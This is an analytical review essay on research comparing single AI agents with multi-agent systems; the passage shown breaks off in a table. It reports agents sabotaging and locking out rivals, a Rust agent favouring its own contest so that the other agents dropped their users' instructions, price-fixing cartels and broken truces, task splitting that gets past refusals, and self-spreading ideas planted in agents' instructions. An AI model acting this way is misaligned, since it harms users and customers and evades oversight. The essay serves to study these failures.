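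Objections also failed to reach the final proposal. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those that had cooperated. Agents that stayed involved tended to accommodate their colleagues, adding caveats to unethical ideas instead of rejecting them. One consultancy proposed to target areas with household incomes below $45,000, and responded to its members' ethical worries by recommending paperwork that would defend the practice to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. A single agent given the same request refused it, offered a plan for responsible lending, and scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics.

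Some of the software failures look more like mix-ups than ethical choices. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false first. Of the 50 articles the team recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent in the matching run. Reviewers did little to prevent such failures because they tended to run the existing tests and approve another agent's code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

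These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues did not, for example, make the team keep emailing an agent that had refused and check whether the final proposal improved.

#### Attempts to change the result

To test whether the design of the organisation matters, the researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication. Hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs, in which messages pass through a central agent, slightly lowered both the business and ethics scores. Changing the structure alone never produced a better combination of the two. The paper leaves tests of safeguards, such as an agent that monitors the others, to future work.

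Instructions had a larger effect. In some of the 90 consultancies, the researchers told a share of the agents to ignore ethics. As that share grew, the ethics score fell and the business score rose. Even a few such agents in an otherwise normal team made its proposals less ethical, without a matching gain for the client.

Single agents resisted these instructions better than teams did, though not always. In the consultancy, telling a single agent to ignore ethics made it refuse more often. In the sepsis task, single agents consistently refused to discharge patients when doing so would endanger their lives, even with explicit permission to act unethically. Teams were more willing to cut costs. In the news task, however, single agents followed the instructions, and their scores ended up close to the teams'.

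Adding more agents to a software team did not clearly lower its ethics scores. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics, and teams of two, four and eight scored between about 0.75 and 0.85. Most of the drop therefore came between one agent and two, as we would expect if dividing the task causes it. With Opus 4.5, however, ethics scores declined as teams grew from one agent to eight.

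### Moral questions

A consultancy differs from a single agent in many ways at once. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task, so they could keep more things the same. They asked models to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 90 moral statements. Some statements concern instrumental harm, which means harming a few people for a greater good. Others concern impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, even when that requires personal sacrifice.

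The researchers put each statement 12 times to six small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then put the same statements to groups of six, either six copies of one model or one copy of each model. The members answered in turn over four rounds, and all of them could read the conversation. The researchers took the average of the last round's answers as the group's answer.

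Single models received the same instructions as group members, including the false statement that they belonged to a group. Without this precaution, a model might have answered differently only because its prompt mentioned colleagues, and the researchers would have mistaken an effect of the prompt for an effect of discussion.

Groups of copies of one model gave noticeably different answers from that model alone. The groups' answers often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the members had strengthened one another's views. The average of the six models' separate answers also didn't predict the mixed group's answers. The shift has no obvious meaning for safety, though, because agreeing more strongly that people should share food with strangers is neither safer nor more dangerous, and the models had no tools to act on their opinions.

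#### Peer pressure

Each agent had to give a one-sentence reason for its answer, and a language model sorted these reasons into categories. One category was peer pressure, where an agent said that it was moving towards the others' view. Models differed enormously in how often they gave this reason for converging:

| Group | Share of responses citing peer pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% |
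| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% |
| Mixed group | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% |

These figures count the reasons agents gave in writing, so they don't measure the share of opinions that peers changed. An agent may write "I agree with the others" when it chose its answer for other reasons, or it may follow its peers without mentioning them.

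The instructions also encouraged convergence by directing agents to consider the others' responses and allowing them to switch to an answer with a stronger rationale. The researchers revised the wording until most groups reached a single answer within four rounds. The convergence of most groups is therefore weak evidence of what agents would do under other instructions. The differences between models are still informative because all of them had the same prompt.

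In another arrangement, a supervisor agent spoke to each member separately and passed on summaries of the others' views. When the researchers told the supervisor to push members away from their first answers, the share of responses citing peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. Hardly any members said they were deferring to the supervisor. But they knew their peers' views only from the supervisor's summaries, so the apparent peer pressure may have been the supervisor's influence.

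#### Framing

Single models' answers were also easy to shift without involving a group. Erisken and colleagues rewrote each statement as its opposite and reversed the answer scale, so that a consistent respondent should choose the same number. For example, one statement was that it is morally correct to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and the reversed version was that it is morally correct to let the millions suffer instead. Most models' scores on instrumental harm shifted a great deal, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. The groups' answers were similarly sensitive to these changes.

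The researchers suggest that models react most strongly to whichever harm a statement mentions first. Another possible explanation is that the models' opinions were consistent. Someone could reasonably disagree with both statements because they think neither torturing people nor abandoning millions is "a morally correct action", but this would look like a complete change of mind on the reversed scale.

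Either way, the scores do not measure a stable moral preference, and a difference between one agent and a group is hard to interpret when rewording the question changes both scores. A later section explains how to check for this. The group members also had four chances to answer, while the single models had one. Asking a single model to reconsider its own answer three times would have shown whether repetition alone pushes answers towards the extremes.

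### Computer tasks in small steps

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, measured harmful actions instead of opinions. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Every instruction appears harmless, but carrying it out would do harm, either because something on the computer is deceptive or because the task itself has a harmful result, such as sending confidential information to an outsider. A safe agent has to notice the danger while it works. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent caused the harm in at least one of three runs.

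Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone had a rate of 73.0%. The rate was 92.7% in CoAct-1, a framework in which one agent plans the work and another carries it out on screen. However, the planner in that system was OpenAI's GPT-5, so this comparison changes the model as well as the number of agents. When Claude filled both roles, the rate was about 90.7%, based on the paper's figures for each task category. This fairer comparison still shows a gap of almost 18 percentage points.

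Other pairings show that whether a group looks safer or more dangerous depends on which member we compare it with. UI-TARS, a small open model, had a rate of 95% alone and about 83% with Claude as its planner. The pair was therefore less dangerous than UI-TARS alone but more dangerous than Claude alone. Two Claudes together are more worrying, because they did worse than one Claude alone.

The two-agent system could also take more steps. Claude working alone had 15, while the planner could assign up to five subtasks of five steps each, or 25 in total. With more steps, a system can finish more tasks, including harmful ones. This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, because the agents' refusals also changed. When Claude refused while working alone, it usually did so at the first step, but it almost never refused when carrying out subtasks in CoAct-1.

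#### What splitting the task does

To find out why, Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Claude alone had consistently refused at the first step but the system with the GPT-5 planner had consistently failed to refuse. They joined the planner's subtasks into one list and gave it to a single Claude agent. The agent's attack success rate was 79.1%, compared with 27.9% when it received the user's original instruction.

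This is one of the most informative results on groups because changing the text given to a single agent was enough to reproduce most of the failure, even though no other agents were involved. In the terms of the survey by Yang and colleagues, much of the effect is inherited.

The researchers also asked Claude to infer from the list what the user had wanted, then used its reconstruction as the instruction. The rate was 86.1%. Claude apparently could not recover the information that had made it suspicious of the original task.

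The selection of tasks inflates these differences. The researchers chose tasks that Claude alone had always refused, and some of those refusals were bound to be luck. This is why the rate on the original instructions was 27.9% rather than zero when they ran the tasks again. The experiment is good evidence that splitting a task can cause this failure, but it does not show how often this happens across all 300 tasks.

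A further experiment varied how finely the planner divided the work. Out of 80 tasks, the planner refused 5 when each subtask allowed only two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. A planner that has to describe an entire workflow is more likely to detect what is wrong with it. Designers can therefore adjust subtask size to increase refusals, although the planner still refused fewer than a fifth of the tasks when it handed them over whole.

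Ding and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems degrade safety in general, which is a broader claim than their comparisons support. Most of the open models in the study had rates above 90% alone, so a framework could have raised those rates only slightly. Claude 4.5 Opus was the safest model alone, at 48.0%, but the researchers did not test it inside a framework.

### Facts that no single agent holds

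In the lending task, some agents saw an ethical problem and failed to stop the others. In August 2026, Anthropic tested a related weakness with a "hidden profile" task, a design that psychologists have long used on people. A group must choose between two options, and the facts that every member knows favour the worse one. The facts that favour the better option are divided among the members, so each knows something the others do not.

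Suppose four agents must hire either candidate A or candidate B. All of them know that A has more experience and a better degree. Each also knows something the others don't. One knows that A invented a reference, for example, and another knows that B ran the same project elsewhere. B is clearly the better choice if they pool what they know, but they will hire A if they discuss only what they all know.

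Anthropic ran 400 such decisions with each of its models, in settings like hiring, investment and buying property. Four agents discussed each decision and then voted, and the group succeeded if most of them chose the better option. For comparison, a single agent received all the facts and decided alone. Single agents were right nearly every time. With most models, groups were right in only 17% to 36% of cases, but with Mythos 5 they were right in about 85%.

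A group succeeded only if at least three of its four agents voted for the correct option. With two options, agents voting by coin toss would succeed in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%, rather than half the time. The groups' success rates ranged from 17% to 36%, so some were close to chance and the worst were clearly below it, as one would expect if the shared facts had misled them.

Single agents scored almost perfectly, which shows that the models could understand the evidence. The groups must therefore have failed to share it or act on it. Anthropic notes that people in groups also keep private facts to themselves, or drop them once a consensus has formed.

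An agent that held all the facts had an advantage that no group member had at the start, so the comparison doesn't show that discussion made the agents worse. To measure the effect of discussion, we would also need to test agents that have only their own share of the facts and cannot talk. They would presumably choose the worse option nearly always, since the task is designed to mislead them. If so, even groups that were right 36% of the time gained something from talking.

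For a company that could give all the facts to one agent, the right comparison is with a single agent, and the results are strong evidence against using a group of most of these models. Where privacy or the volume of material makes that impossible, the useful question is how to get more out of the group's discussion. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models will help, but its groups still chose wrongly in about 15% of decisions that a single agent with all the facts would almost always have got right.

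### A search for software flaws

By contrast, Anthropic's experiment with software flaws, described earlier, seems to show an advantage for groups. The 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used more computation and could choose where to search.

The swarm's advantage shrinks as we allow for these differences. The swarm found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2, so the ratio falls from almost 13 to about three. If we count only the flaws in the core directories, where the independent agents had to search, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

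Anthropic calls the two methods comparable at this point, which seems fair. A ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of a difference when one side of it is based on 21 flaws and the share inside the core directories is approximate. The calculation also puts the swarm at a slight disadvantage because it includes tokens the swarm spent searching elsewhere.

Coordination may have helped the swarm choose where to look, since its agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built tools for themselves. But independent agents could also have chosen where to look if Anthropic had let them, so the flaws in other directories aren't clear evidence that coordination helped. The experiment lacks a comparison with 45 agents that have the same freedom and the same number of tokens but no forum. Those agents might have found fewer flaws than the swarm because they kept finding the same ones, or they might have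 done just as well.

The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Someone securing this software would do well to use both. The choice of model also mattered a lot. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview.

### What differed besides the number of agents

In all five comparisons, a single agent's performance was a poor predictor of the group's. The size and even the direction of the difference varied between studies. Teams were less ethical than single agents with Opus 4.1, but only barely so with Opus 4.5. Groups wasted decisive information with most of Anthropic's models but used most of it with Mythos 5. None of the comparisons matched the single-agent and group conditions exactly.

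| Comparison | Single agent or separate agents | Group | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, consultancy | One agent simulates a discussion among roles | Agents with separate roles exchange emails | Tokens, instructions, and how much of the request each agent considers |
| Erisken and colleagues | One model answers once | Six agents answer over four rounds | Number of chances to answer |
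| Ding and colleagues, Claude in both roles | One agent sees the user's instruction | A planner passes subtasks to an operator | Step limits, and what the operator knows |
| Anthropic, hidden profile | One agent holds all the facts | Four agents each hold some | Distribution of facts |
| Anthropic, software flaws | Independent agents search assigned places | A swarm searches where it likes | Tokens, search area and peer review |

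Some of these differences are inherent in group work. A planner is useful mainly because it knows things the operator doesn't, and a hidden-profile task requires that some facts be hidden from some members. Researchers could remove other differences, such as unequal token budgets. Shen and colleagues gave their single coding agent extra iterations, but they don't describe any attempt to match token use in the consultancy, where many agents worked on one proposal. More computation might explain why the teams' plans were more detailed and scored higher for business, but it is less obvious why it would make the plans less ethical.

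Dividing a task among agents seems to cause much of the harm. The agents in the consultancy divided a request, the planner in OS-BLIND divided an instruction, and Anthropic divided a set of facts. In each case, a single agent that saw everything did better. Similarly, in the coding experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents that could not see each other's work did far worse than one agent with both requests. In MAEBE and the search for software flaws, by contrast, every member of the group had the whole task. The MAEBE groups shifted their opinions without any clear harm, and the swarm was about as efficient as the independent agents in the core directories.

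If dividing the task causes the trouble, developers may be able to prevent much of it by showing each agent the original request, and they can easily test for it by giving a single agent the fragment it would receive in deployment. That test will miss trouble caused by the agents' influence on one another, as when consultants accommodate their colleagues' bad ideas. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need a control arm, described in a later section, in which agents have the same fragments but cannot communicate. Of the five comparisons, only the search for software flaws included several agents working separately, and those agents differed from the swarm in other ways.

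A company deciding whether to replace one agent with a team can use these results without knowing the cause, provided that its team and model resemble those in the study. The match between models is a particular weakness, because the newest model Shen and colleagues tested dates from November 2025, and in most of their settings a single model generation removed nearly all of the gap.

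## Experiments in which agents compete, bargain or influence one another

Price agreements, truces and sabotage between rivals require at least two agents, so researchers mostly compare groups with other groups rather than with a single agent.

### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic studied conflict by giving three copies of one model incompatible instructions. Each agent had to convert the same Python program, held on a separate machine, to a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. It designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

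With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. They cut off one another's access, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised what they were doing. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

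That 98% is unlikely to be luck, since with 120 episodes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99.5%. But it covers only how the episodes ended. In some of them, an agent running Mythos 5 locked the others out before letting them back in, and Anthropic still counted these episodes as truces. An operator would want to know how often this happened if staff or other agents had lost access in the meantime.

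A truce can also be a poor result for the users. In some episodes the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. In several others, agents running Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had approved the contest.

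#### Other agents or just an obstacle?

It is less clear what the agents were reacting to. Each one saw its work vanish and unfamiliar programs appear, which a faulty backup system could also have caused. Researchers could check this by giving the task to a single agent while a simple program restores the Python version every few minutes. If the agent attacked that program just as hard, a single-agent test could have revealed the behaviour. The finding would also be less worrying, because disabling a faulty program is normal maintenance, unlike locking out a colleague.

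Testers could check for escalation by having one agent face a recording of everything two rivals did in an earlier episode. The recorded rivals cannot respond to the agent, so if a live group does more damage than the agent does against the recording, the live agents are probably provoking one another.

Anthropic reports neither comparison, but its transcripts show that some agents were thinking about other parties. One agent running Mythos Preview considered cutting off two other accounts and noted that this might harm real colleagues. The truces are better evidence of this, because all three agents had to agree to them, and an agent could not have negotiated a truce with a backup system.

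Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they did not consider what the other agents might be trying to do. An easy test would be to tell the agents at the start that two others have conflicting orders. If Anthropic is right, the older models should then behave much better.

#### The crowded queue

Agents can also get in one another's way without hostility, as they seemed to in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

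These numbers don't establish a harmful group effect, since a single agent sending 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million in about 22 hours. To show that crowding was the problem, we would need to know how many jobs the system would have accepted in the same time from one agent, or from a group that took turns. Anthropic gives neither figure. The natural next step would be to repeat the run with the shared forum that Anthropic proposes and count the accepted jobs.

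### Setting prices

In the Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition, sellers of identical goods set their prices at the same time, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest.

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each shop $10 wholesale. A hundred customers each want one lamp and will pay up to $20. If both shops charge $20, they split the customers and make $500 each. But if one shop cuts its price to $19, it gets all the customers and makes $900. The other shop then has a reason to charge $18, and so on, until the price is close to $10 and neither shop makes much. Here $10 is the competitive price and $20 is the collusive price.

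Undercutting is always more profitable if the shops set prices only once, but if they set them every week, the fear of retaliation can keep the price at $20. A shop that cuts to $19 makes $900 in the first week but almost nothing after that if its rival responds with a lasting price war. By the end of the second week, it would have made more ($1,000) by keeping its price at $20.

Collusion is harder with more sellers. If eight shops share the customers, each makes only $125 a week at the collusive price, so a shop would need eight weeks of cooperation to earn more than it could from one week of undercutting.

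#### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's pricing experiment, described earlier, was a Bertrand game with three to eight sellers. When the sellers had a private channel, one agent pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. The agreement on minimum prices came by the third round.

Sellers with no private channel still matched prices through a public board. Anthropic doesn't report how high prices were with or without the private channel, so we can't tell how much the channel cost customers. It also doesn't report how many games it ran, or whether eight agents colluded as readily as three.

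Matching prices don't prove that the sellers have an agreement. In the lamp example, fierce competition also leads both shops to charge about $10. Customers suffer only if both shops charge well above that.

Sellers that all run on one model may charge matching high prices without coordinating. Two copies that never see each other's prices might both add 60% to the wholesale cost, for the same reason that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A tester could check for this by hiding the rivals' prices. If the agents still charged the same high price, they would not be coordinating.

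A seller might also copy the prices on a public board because that is easier than working out its own. To distinguish this from a cartel, the tester could force one agent to cut its price and watch the others. Agents that just copy would follow the price down and stay there for as long as the first agent did. Members of a cartel might cut their prices even further to punish it, then return to the high price once it gave in. This test isn't needed for the agents in Anthropic's private channel, because they put their agreements in writing.

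#### Agents that cannot talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) looked more closely at agents that interact only through prices. Two agents running GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. They could see all the prices from the last 100 periods, along with their own firm's sales and profits, and they wrote notes to themselves between periods. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit but were not told that their competitor was an AI.

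The two products were similar but not identical, so a firm that charged slightly more kept some of its customers. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sold

q₁ = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1),

where A₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) and A₂ = e^(8 − 4p₂). The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit cost 1 to make. With this formula, firms that compete in a single period would both charge about 1.47 and make a profit of about 22 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and make about 34 from each. These figures give us a scale on which to place the agents' prices.

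Fish and colleagues used two prompts that differed by only a couple of sentences. In one, they repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit. In the other, they encouraged it to explore risky or aggressive options and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran 21 games with each prompt and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods.

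Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents given the first prompt consistently said, when asked, that charging less sells more, so the remark about undercutting told the agents nothing new. The second prompt probably worked by changing what they paid attention to. A company could therefore raise its customers' prices by changing a prompt's wording in a way that looks harmless to its own lawyers.

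In some games with the first prompt, prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. Both members of a cartel would make more money at a lower price, so some of the high prices may reflect poor judgment instead of collusion. However, the researchers had chosen GPT-4 because it was the best of the models they tried at setting prices for a firm with no competitor, so it was not generally bad at the task.

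#### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans to find out why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which had also led to higher prices.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers ran an experiment. They went back to an early point in a game, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and let it set a price. They did this with three sentences, for both agents in all 42 games, at each of 12 periods, 3,024 combinations in all. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had without the change.

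The worry about price wars can therefore raise prices. It is less certain how much it raised them in the original games, because only about 0.3% of the sentences mentioned it. Fish and colleagues call it a contributing factor.

They also found that an agent tended to lower its price after its rival did, and to keep it lower for several periods. The pattern was stronger with the first prompt. Retaliation like this can keep prices high, as in the lamp example. It is better evidence of collusion than high prices alone because it is about how the agents respond to each other. But an agent that just drifted towards its rival's price would produce much the same pattern.

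Whether this counts as "collusion" depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use the word when learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. That definition covers harm to customers but does not require an agreement, or even an intention to cooperate. They report that their results also hold when the two firms use different pricing agents, and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

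Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, rather than what prices to charge, and eventually split the products between them. This could again have an innocent explanation, since firms often specialise in whatever they can make most cheaply. A tester could make each product cost the same for every firm to produce and see whether the firms still divide the market.

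### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a longer and less controlled test of business behaviour called Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, Futurism reports, several agents each manage a machine at the same location and compete for customers.

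Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round of a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents ran their machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average.

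Opus 5 also broke the most truces. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later made similar proposals.

A cartel whose members keep cheating does less harm to customers than one whose members honor their agreements. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know what customers paid. It is more useful as a measure of what the agents are inclined to do, because Andon Labs did not ask them to form cartels, although it did ask them to make as much money as possible.

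Results from different rounds are hard to compare because the rivals change. An agent that never joined a cartel may have faced competitors that never proposed one. Comparisons within a round are fairer. For example, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion.

#### Changing the training

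None of these tests show why the agents were inclined to act as they did. A change that Anthropic made to its training provides some evidence on this. Earlier Claude models had lied, threatened rivals, formed cartels and refused refunds in Arena. Anderson writes that Anthropic blamed training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

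Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had. The company found no cases of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Even so, changing a model's training gives better evidence about causes than any number of observations of one model. When Opus 4.7 forms cartels, the cause could be its business training, its general ability, the instruction to make money or the behaviour of its rivals, and repeating the same experiment won't show which of these matter. If a developer removes one of them and the model forms fewer cartels, that is a reason to think it mattered.

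Ideally, this experiment would compare two copies of a model whose training differs only in the suspect part, with both facing the same rivals. Comparing two commercial releases doesn't isolate that part, because developers change many things between releases. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors in Vending-Bench, and an agent that is worse at business may make fewer deals of every kind, including illegal ones.

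Andon Labs saw the power-seeking and deceptive negotiation return in Fable 5, which also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation. Either Anthropic brought back something like the old training, or other kinds of training can lead to the same behaviour. If other kinds can, removing one part of the training would not be a lasting solution.

### Trusting other agents

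Agents also affect one another by supplying information. Anthropic tested how well a model copes with a source that lies. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable.

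As the liar lied more often, accuracy on the route task fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the agents with a simple rule that accepts every report and another that discards a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the performance of a perfect lie detector.

The scouts followed a script, so the experiment tested only one agent. Scripting made it possible to vary the rate of lying while keeping everything else fixed, which would be difficult with live agents. But a scripted liar cannot change its story when it loses the agent's trust, so a live one may be harder to catch.

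### Habits that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how agents come to share a convention. In the experiment, 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

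The whole group ended up using a single letter with all four models the researchers tested, although no agent had an incentive to bring the group to agreement. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The researchers ran the ten-letter game 40 times with each of two Llama 3 models, 27 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 times with the older Llama 2.

The groups preferred certain letters even when the individual agents did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is well within chance. By their third game, they picked it 56.3% of the time. From then on, agents encountered M more often than Q, so choosing M was more likely to earn them points, and the groups tended to settle on it.

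The bias came from how the agents reacted to their experience. Nearly all of them repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after one failure, but after two failures they favored M. An agent that had failed to match with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, which is true if the tester looks only at an agent's first choice. But a more thorough single-agent test could find the 85% and 45% figures, because they describe what a single agent does with a given history. Such a test would need to try only 1,024 full histories with two letters and a memory of five games, but ten billion with ten letters, at which point running the group is easier.

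#### Stubborn minorities

The researchers then took groups that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else varied from 2% in one case (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% in another (16 of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that point to a threshold of about 25%.

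Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less popular letter switched to the other one even without stubborn agents. If the researchers had not run this control, they would have credited a small minority of stubborn agents with a change that was going to happen anyway.

This is weak evidence that one malicious agent could corrupt 47 others, because the letters were arbitrary and the agents earned points for conforming. An agent has much better reasons to resist a harmful norm than an arbitrary letter like M.

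Beliefs with some content may also be hard to dislodge. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that removing an established belief from a population of agents was harder than preventing it would have been. Agents' receptiveness to a claim depended on how plausible it was, how reliable its source seemed and what they already believed. Giving them a simple prior belief could make them reject a claim every time.

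### Ideas that spread themselves

The experiments in *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, come closer to a safety problem. They examine ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents, both in a small team and in a long chain of brief encounters.

In the first, six agents running the same model worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages. A language model had written many versions of these instructions and refined the ones that spread best. At the end, an LLM judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the ideology.

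An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it often plotted against teammates that had not, but they rarely took truly harmful actions. In 1 of 20 trials, they went as far as probing the computer system around them.

The pattern of contacts also mattered, since the ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, who would then have to persuade the rest. Only the contacts had changed, so this comparison is good evidence that interaction had an effect.

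#### Longer chains

In the second setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation, except for what they had saved in their files. One of these files, which the agent could edit, became part of its permanent instructions. The researchers followed ideas through up to ten meetings in a row.

Some of the ideas were ideologies, and others told agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete files. Among agents newly infected with the second kind, 88% had saved the idea in their permanent instructions, and 55% of these agents' attempts to pass it on succeeded. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. Overall, about half of attempts succeeded, so an infected agent that met more than two new agents would infect more than one on average, which is the threshold for growth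 in the simple model of spread.

The ideologies often changed as they passed from agent to agent. A doctrine about American dominance turned into remarks about the agents' dependence on a particular kind of computer system, and a call for AI rights became a vague practice of treating the next agent as real. The infection rate did not fall as the message faded, so counting only infections would have missed the loss of the original ideology. Testing a single exchange would also have missed it.

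#### Why the researchers consider the risk limited

A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new versions of the ideas that could get past it. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the infected agent to remove the idea from its instructions.

Agents were also harder to infect when they had a task or believed a message came from social media. When the researchers built a small social network for the agents, their usual method failed to produce an idea that spread. They had some success only after combining an idea with conventional malicious software.

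Susceptibility differed greatly between models, and their age and capability did not fully explain the differences. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the instructions to act. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to these instructions as the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one kind of idea therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

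Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a real but currently limited threat. That seems reasonable for attacks like theirs, which took effort to construct and which a warning could defeat, but it is less reassuring about ideas that arise by themselves among agents working on a long task. The researchers optimised their ideas mainly for two models, gave agents little time to act, and mostly used agents with almost nothing else in memory. Anderson suggests the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in a real swarm.

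## Open-ended trials without a control group

*Mind Viruses* had to specify in advance which ideas to plant and what would count as an infection. In an open-ended trial, by contrast, researchers give agents tools, time and few constraints, then search the records for behaviour that nobody predicted. Such trials are good for discovering behaviour but much worse for explaining it, because they usually have no control arm, meaning a second version of the trial without the suspected cause.

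Two trials from 2026 were open-ended and had no control group. In the first, agents lived in simulated towns and interacted mostly with one another. In the second, the agents had real email accounts and computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the New York company Emergence, which put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. In four towns, all the agents ran the same model, with a different model in each town, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Each town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for tasks such as sending messages, voting on laws and searching the internet. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on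 who deserved credits.

The towns turned out very differently. The crime figures below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on Emergence AI's website, and the rest come from the paper.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
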